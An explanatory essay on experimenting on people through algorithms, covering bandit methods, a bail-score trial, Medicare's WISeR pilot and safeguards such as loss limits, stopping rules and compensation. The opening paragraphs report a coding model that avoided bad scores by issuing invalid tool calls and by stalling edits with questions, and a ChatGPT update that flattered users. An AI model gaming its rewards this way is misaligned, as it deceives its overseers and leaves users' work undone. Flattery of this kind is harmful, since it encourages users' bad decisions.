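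The system also learned behaviors the company did not want. Composer acts on a user's computer by issuing commands called tool calls, and the company at first discarded examples in which a call was invalid. Composer learned to issue an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid a bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. The company noticed that editing was declining and changed the scoring. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to go unnoticed with real users, and that each one "essentially becomes a bug report". But customers have to put up with the bug until the company notices it.

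OpenAI had a more serious failure in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT too flattering and agreeable. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also tried the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company began to withdraw it three days later.

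The live test measured whether people liked the answers. People can like a flattering answer that encourages a bad decision or a delusion, and a thumbs-up doesn't record that harm. An employment office would make the same mistake if it judged its programmes by how satisfied participants were on the last day.

Both companies published what they had learned, including some of their errors. But a customer can't find out from a general post on a website that she is in a test today, or that today's version differs from yesterday's.

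### A bail score in Dane County

People can also run an experiment to test an algorithm that does not itself experiment. Between 2017 and 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score that predicts whether someone under arrest will miss court or be arrested again if released. Judges saw the score in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. A judge still decided every case, and chance determined only whether the judge saw the score, so the experiment differed from Dworkin's checkerboard law, though it looks similar.

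Defendants in either group could be harmed. A misleading score might lead a judge to jail someone who would otherwise have gone free, and a judge who saw no score might jail someone whom a useful score might have freed. A judge might also wrongly release a dangerous person, who could then harm someone in neither group.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,891 of the cases and found that showing judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) found that the recommendations did not significantly improve judges' decisions about cash bail, and that following the algorithm alone would have given worse results. Other courts were already using the score. Without comparison cases in which judges didn't see it, Dane County could easily have credited the algorithm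 with good decisions the judges would have made anyway.

### Medicare's test of prior authorization

The largest current American example, a Medicare pilot called WISeR, is less carefully designed. Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, has rarely made doctors ask permission before treating patients in its traditional programme. Since January 2026, WISeR has required this permission, called prior authorization, in six states for services that officials consider vulnerable to fraud and waste, such as steroid injections for back pain. A doctor who doesn't ask first faces a review before Medicare pays. Private companies review the requests, and Medicare encourages them to use AI.

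The pilot's review applies only in certain states. An injection given in Cincinnati is subject to it, while one given across the river in Kentucky is not. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) chose the states by criteria rather than at random. According to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, it chose them partly because they would allow a useful comparison and partly for their geography and the number of services they provide.

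The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* summarizes the first study of the pilot's effects. Researchers at Minnesota and Brown University compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country over the two years before the launch and the six months after it. Injections for back pain fell 15% below what trends elsewhere would suggest, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Services that officials had planned to include but then left out did not decline, so the new requirement probably caused the drop.

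The reduction in injections shrank from about 21% in the first three months to 9% in the next three, while the reduction in other services shrank only from 21% to 18%. Doctors may have learned how to get requests approved, or the companies may have fixed early faults. The main question for the pilot is whether patients went without wasteful care or necessary care, but Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that the researchers can't yet tell.

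The comparison also can't isolate the effect of AI, because the six states received a permission requirement, private reviewers, new software and a new way of paying the reviewers all at once. Clerks applying the same requirement without AI might have caused the same fall. To learn what AI adds, CMS would have to compare reviews with and without it under otherwise similar conditions.

The payments are the most troubling part, because the companies receive a share of the savings from their reviews and so earn money when Medicare does not pay for a treatment. CMS requires a human clinician to review every refusal, audits the companies, and withholds a company's payment for a refusal if the patient later wins an appeal. But patients can appeal only a denied claim, so they must have the treatment first. Someone who can't risk paying for an injection herself has no claim to appeal, although her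 doctor may resubmit the request any number of times.

Doctors and patients complained early, and some called the trial "horrendous", according to *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records and obtained about 1,000 pages. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) finds widespread delays and denials in those pages, as well as reports of harm to patients. The group is a critic of the programme, but the government's own letters confirm many of the delays.

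Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters that CMS sent its contractors between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the contractor was supposed to decide within three. In Arizona, the contractor had sent no decision letters at all. The contractors that replied blamed a rushed start. Hanson notes that the CMS letters do not show whether anyone lost care they needed. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval.

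CMS announced the pilot and published its rules, so patients could know it existed. The public learned how badly the pilot had started mainly because a campaign group went to court. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the document launching the pilot to Congress before it took effect. The office also concluded that the document "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies.

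The WISeR pilot was still running in November 2026 under a temporary funding law that expires on 11 December. A House committee had approved a bill that would ban spending on the pilot, but the bill stalled, and in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. Unless Congress or CMS stops the pilot, it will continue until the end of 2031, and CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and services.

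## Which limits and safeguards make exploration easier to justify?

A safeguard works only against the harm it was designed for, and many also slow learning. Medicare's WISeR pilot, for example, had human review and a right of appeal, but neither helped a patient whose doctor was still waiting for a decision letter.

### A limit on the total loss

A learning system may do serious damage to a service before it learns anything useful. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, illustrate the problem with a fictional company that wants to try new versions of its website but can never afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue. They require the system's total result to stay above a fixed share of what the usual option would have produced, at every moment and not just at the end. After t decisions,

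μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

where μ₀ is the average result of the usual option and α is the share that the operator is willing to lose.

Suppose the employment office decides that it may not place over 5% fewer people than programme A would, and that programme B places 20% of people at worst. A would place 300 of the first 1,000 jobseekers, so the office may lose up to 15 placements. Sending a person to B instead of A lowers expected placements by at most 0.10, so at most 150 of the 1,000 may go to B. Because the limit applies from the start, the first six jobseekers must go to A, and the seventh may go to B. If the first results take three months to arrive and 3,000 jobseekers are assigned in that time, at most 450 of them will have gone to B, compared with 1,500 under Thompson sampling.

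Wu and colleagues propose Conservative UCB, which works like ordinary UCB but also keeps a running total of results. Before trying a new option, it calculates the lowest total consistent with the evidence. If that total would break the limit, it uses the usual option instead, which rebuilds the margin for trying new options later. If B places 20% of people and results arrive at once, ordinary UCB would send about 275 of the first 1,000 people to B.

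The figure of 150 depends on the office being right about B's worst case. An office that knew nothing about B would have to allow for a placement rate of zero, and could send only 50 of the first 1,000 people to B until good results came in. If the office used B's expected rate of 28% instead of the worst case, the same 5% limit would allow 750.

This limit slows learning. Wu and colleagues prove a bound on the extra regret that grows in proportion to 1/α, so halving the permitted loss doubles the bound. They also show that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The evidence that the method works comes from proofs and simulations. In the simulations of *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), ordinary UCB sometimes broke the limit, while algorithms that checked it at every step never did but performed somewhat worse. *Conservative Contextual Linear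 Bandits* (2016) extends the guarantee to systems that use information about each person.

The guarantee protects the service as a whole but not the woman in B. The office could lose the same 15 placements by sending 50 people to a programme that places nobody. It could also save up its allowance for a year by sending everyone to A, then send more than 2,100 people in a row to B without breaking the limit, even if B places only 20%. A monthly limit would prevent this, but the office would also need a limit on what any one person may lose.

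MacKay's rule would set such a limit. It forbids an agency to give anyone a policy it expects to be worse than the best one it can sustain. He applies it to a trial in Nairobi, in which researchers and the city's water company sent disconnection notices to some households with unpaid bills in poor settlements, then cut off those that still did not pay. If the company could have afforded to supply everyone regardless of payment, the trial broke the rule. MacKay thinks the company probably could not. Applied strictly, the rule would also stop an office from trying B if it expected B to do two points worse than A. To try B, the office would have to adopt a slightly looser limit and defend the difference.

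### Granting what would have been refused

A lender can explore by approving a random selection of the applicants it would normally refuse, while still approving everyone it would normally accept. One version of Kilbertus and colleagues' method works this way. The risk is that some of the additional borrowers receive loans they cannot repay.

*Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) reduces the risk of exploration by adding a floor, a minimum score set below the usual cut-off. A lender with a cut-off of 700 and a floor of 650 would approve everyone above 700, approve some people between 650 and 700 at random, and refuse everyone below 650. The experimental loans then go to the people who came closest to qualifying.

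The algorithm sets the floor from its estimate of how scores are spread among people who would default. It picks a reference point in that spread, then places the floor so that half of the would-be defaulters between the floor and the cut-off score below the reference point. If the cut-off is at the 80th percentile of would-be defaulters' scores, a reference point at the 50th percentile puts the floor at the 20th, and one at the 60th puts it at the 40th. If the next batch of loans doesn't split evenly around the reference point, the algorithm corrects its estimate and moves both the floor and the cut-off. The lender also explores less often as its estimates improve.

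Yang and colleagues prove that the estimates eventually become accurate, provided that the distribution of scores has a single peak and only one of its features, such as the average, is unknown. The lender never sees how anyone below the floor would have done, so it may never find out if the distribution has a different shape there.

In their simulations, exploration without a floor corrected the estimates faster and led to fewer wrong decisions in total. Exploration with a floor did better when errors counted more the further an applicant was from the cut-off. They also tested the method on existing data, including census records of 48,842 Americans, which they used to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The records contained only 1,080 high earners who were not white, so the algorithm could correct its estimate for that group only after the researchers added artificial data. In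 this work, no lender tested the method on real applicants.

Yang and colleagues also consider having the lender explore with smaller loans. The lender loses less if a borrower defaults, but it also learns less from each repayment, because some people who repay a small loan would default on a large one. In their simulations, where half of the unqualified borrowers repaid the small loan, the lender learned more slowly but the total cost was lower. Small loans make most sense when a default on a large loan is very expensive and the lender won't soon face many more applicants, who would be harmed by its less accurate rule.

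Exploring only in people's favour requires the favourable decision to produce data. This is true of loans but not of tax audits, where the favourable decision is to skip the audit and the tax authority then learns nothing. An employer with a fixed number of interviews can't use the method either, unless it adds more interviews.

The employment office could adapt the idea by offering B to people who finish A without finding work. Nobody would lose a place in A, but the office would learn only how well B works for this group, who may find it harder to get a job than newcomers do.

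### Letting people's preferences count

Some jobseekers may prefer B even if it places slightly fewer people in jobs, perhaps because it is closer to home. In *Incorporating ethics and welfare into randomized experiments*, Narita (2021) designed a lottery that takes account of what participants want and how much each is likely to benefit.

In Narita's experimental design, a computer gives every participant the same imaginary budget to spend on chances of getting each treatment. A chance costs less for people whom the treatment is likely to help more. The computer adjusts the prices until demand matches the number of places, then mixes in an ordinary lottery so that everyone has some chance of every treatment. Because the researchers know everyone's odds, they can compare people who had the same odds but received different treatments, and combine those comparisons into an unbiased estimate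 of the treatments' effects. Narita proves that no other design with the same places and minimum odds could do better for some participants, on preferences or predicted benefit, without doing worse for others.

Narita tested the design in a simulation based on a real experiment in Kenya, which had protected springs from contamination to reduce diarrhoea among children. The simulation gave each of 1,540 households between a 20% and an 80% chance of a protected spring. Households valued their assignments 89% more than under an ordinary trial, as measured by the days of work they would give up for them. Predicted child diarrhoea fell by a further 0.8 percentage points. The estimates of the treatment's effect were almost as precise as in an ordinary trial. The benefits may be exaggerated, because Narita used the same estimates to set the odds and to measure the gains.

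Participants might lie about their preferences to get better odds. In Narita's simulations, lying usually left households worse off, and even the most successful lies gained them little. *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) notes that the design only approximately removes the incentive to lie, and proposes alternatives that reward honesty but benefit participants less. *Incorporating Participants' Welfare into Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2022) extends Narita's design to trials with several stages, which suits agencies that make repeated decisions about the same people.

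The design answers the objection that a lottery ignores people's wishes, but it is useful only where those wishes or the predicted benefits differ. If every jobseeker prefers A and would benefit from it equally, the design becomes an ordinary lottery. With two programmes, it also ignores how strongly people feel. Someone who slightly prefers A and someone desperate to get it will both spend their whole budget on A, and will have the same odds if their predicted benefits are the same.

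### Why no design meets every demand

Picard (2023), in *Does Personalized Allocation Make Our Experimental Designs More Fair?*, judges an experiment's fairness to its participants by four criteria: how much they benefit, whether the allocation rule is simple and known in advance, whether participants have equal opportunity regardless of protected characteristics such as sex or race, and how little personal data the experiment uses.

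Picard's example shows how these conflict. It has four equally large groups, defined by one characteristic that is allowed to affect the decision and one that is not. Suppose the first is whether someone has a driving licence and the second is whether they are a man or a woman. A treatment raises the average result from 1 to 2 for men without a licence, and from 1 to 6 for women with one. It lowers the result from 3 to 1 for women without a licence, and from 2 to 1 for men with one. Once each design has learned whom the treatment helps, Picard's figures imply the following averages.

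| Design | Average result | Same odds for everyone | Same odds for men and women with the same licence status | Personal data used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even lottery | 2.13 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Adaptive, using both characteristics | 3.25 | No | No | Licence and sex |
| Adaptive, ignoring sex | 2.75 | No | Yes | Licence |

The design with the best average has to treat men and women with the same licence status differently, which requires data on everyone's sex. Ignoring sex lowers the average by half a point. The lottery is simple, equal and private, but half of the participants get whichever option is worse for them.

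Picard simulated these three designs and a fourth, which uses both characteristics but keeps everyone's chance of treatment away from 0 and 1 so that learning can continue. Each design suited someone who cared almost entirely about one criterion, but none reached the best solution for someone who gave weight to several. If the treatment helped everyone, an agency could give it to everyone and the conflict would disappear, but the agency would have nothing left to learn about whom to treat.

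An office that calls its method fair therefore has to say which of these criteria it is giving up and why. A lottery that sends one jobseeker in sixty to B does well on three of the criteria, and the small number of people in B limits how badly it does on the first.

### Deciding when to stop

A stopping rule addresses the complaint that the office keeps sending people to B after it knows that B is worse. Abramowicz and colleagues note that medical trials normally end early if one treatment is clearly better. If the employment office checked its results after each person and stopped once it was 99% sure whether B's rate is 20% or 36%, it would need around 75 people on average instead of 200.

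That saving depends on quick results. If results take three months and the office enrols all 200 people in the first weeks, they will arrive too late to spare anyone. Spreading the 200 over a year would allow the office to stop after enrolling about 125, but it would wait more than seven months for its answer. Meanwhile, everyone outside the trial would still go to A, even if B was better. Stopping a trial after a run of good luck can also make an option look better than it is.

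The office has to decide how sure it must be before ending the experiment. Abramowicz and colleagues warn against adopting a conventional statistical threshold such as 5%, which is arbitrary. It makes more sense to base the decision on how serious a mistake would be. An office that can easily switch back to A can end the experiment sooner than one that is about to close A for good.

A stopping rule should also account for effects on people outside the trial. MacKay cites evidence that trials of cash payments raised the price of foods such as meat and eggs for people who received nothing. A rule based only on outcomes for recipients would not have counted this effect.

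An exploring system may not have a natural end, so it also needs a date on which it stops unless someone decides to continue. Abramowicz, in a separate article, suggests that the results of an experiment could take effect automatically. For example, the office could announce in advance that it will adopt B if at least 56 of the 200 people find work. This addresses the suspicion that officials will ignore an unwelcome result, but it also commits them to acting on a misleading one, for instance if a large local employer closes during the trial. An exception for such events would have to be narrow, or officials could use it to avoid results they dislike.

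### Notice, review and appeal

MacKay wants the agency to tell the public, before an experiment begins, why it expects to complete the experiment, what the experiment will add to existing knowledge and how policymakers could use the results. An agency using a system that explores would also have to publish the system's options, the current odds of being assigned each one and the largest loss the system may impose on anyone. Advance notice lets people object in time to affect the experiment. It may also affect what the office learns, because jobseekers who know that B is being tested may avoid it or make less effort there.

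Independent review is meant to stop officials or companies from approving their own experiments. It can fail, as it did when the Reddit experiment's ethics committee could only advise and the Facebook experiment's review board never examined the study. A review body has to see the plan before the experiment affects anyone and have the power to halt it later.

Adaptive systems make this harder because they have no fixed plan to approve. Reviewers could instead approve limits: the options the system may use, the share of people it may send to each, the largest expected loss per person and the end date. The system could change the odds of each option within those limits, but the office would have to return to the reviewers before adding a third programme. This would delay some useful experiments. Nobody seems to have measured whether such reviews prevent harm in automated public decisions.

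Appeals work best before the draw, because people who leave B afterwards distort the comparison with A. The office could let jobseekers or their caseworkers ask for an exemption beforehand, for example because someone is about to lose her home. It would then learn nothing about how B works for the people it exempts. Jobseekers still need to be able to appeal later in case of unexpected hardship.

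American law is unlikely to force agencies to adopt these protections. *Rigorous Policy Pilots* reviews court cases and agency practice and concludes that experiments are presumptively legal and unlikely to face procedural hurdles merely because they are experiments. The protections would mostly have to come from agencies' own rules or from Congress.

Abramowicz and colleagues suggest that, once governments have more experience with randomized trials, agencies should normally issue "randomization impact statements" to justify why they are implementing particular policies. These statements are meant to encourage testing. They would protect the people in an experiment only if they also had to set out those people's possible losses and the limits on those losses. There seems to be no evidence yet of how such statements would work in practice, and agencies might come to treat them as a formality.

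### Paying the people who bear the loss

Compensation addresses the complaint that some people are made worse off to gain knowledge that benefits others. At the employment office, the payments would be small. If a job is worth €10,000 to a jobseeker, a drop of two percentage points in the chance of getting one amounts to a loss of €200. Paying that to all 200 people in B would cost €40,000, while the trial's expected gain of 354 placements in the first year would be worth about €3.5 million.

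The office could also wait for the results before paying. If B turns out to place only 20%, each person sent there had a chance of work ten points lower than in A, a loss worth €1,000. Nobody can tell which 20 of them would have found a job in A, so the office would have to pay everyone sent to B.

Payment can interfere with what the office is trying to learn. The payment should not depend on whether the person finds work, because that would change her reasons for looking. The problem is worse for a lender. If it promises to forgive experimental loans that go wrong, borrowers have less reason to repay, and the lender no longer learns how they would behave with an ordinary loan. Charging less interest would be better, though it also makes the loan easier to repay.

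MacKay lists whether and how much to pay participants in policy experiments among the questions that still need work. Money can't make up for every loss, so an office that pays compensation still has to limit how much anyone can lose. A payment of €1,000 is little help to someone who became homeless because she found work three months too late. The case for paying is strongest when the office has not asked for consent, because the people in B have had no chance to say what payment they would accept.

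### Rules for systems that go on learning

A regulator may approve a system that later learns to behave quite differently. The EU's AI Act addresses this through the term "substantial modification". *Article 3*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies the term to changes after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. *Recital 128*, an introductory passage explaining the rule, calls for a new assessment if a high-risk system's purpose changes or if a change may affect its compliance. Changes from continued learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start.

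A provider could therefore describe the programmes a system may choose between, the range the odds must stay within and how often they change. Adjustments within that description would probably need no new assessment, while adding an unplanned programme might. But a provider can't list every set of odds an adaptive system may reach, and it is unclear whether setting a range is enough to determine the changes in advance. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) lists substantial modification among the concepts that the Act either leaves undefined or defines in a way that raises as many questions as it answers.

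The rule encourages providers to set limits before release, much as a review body would. It makes systems somewhat less flexible, because they can't freely adopt an option that nobody thought of at the start. It does not cap the number of people who receive the worse option, so a system could send thousands of jobseekers to B without this counting as a substantial modification, if the provider had planned for it. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so there is no evidence of how well the rule works.
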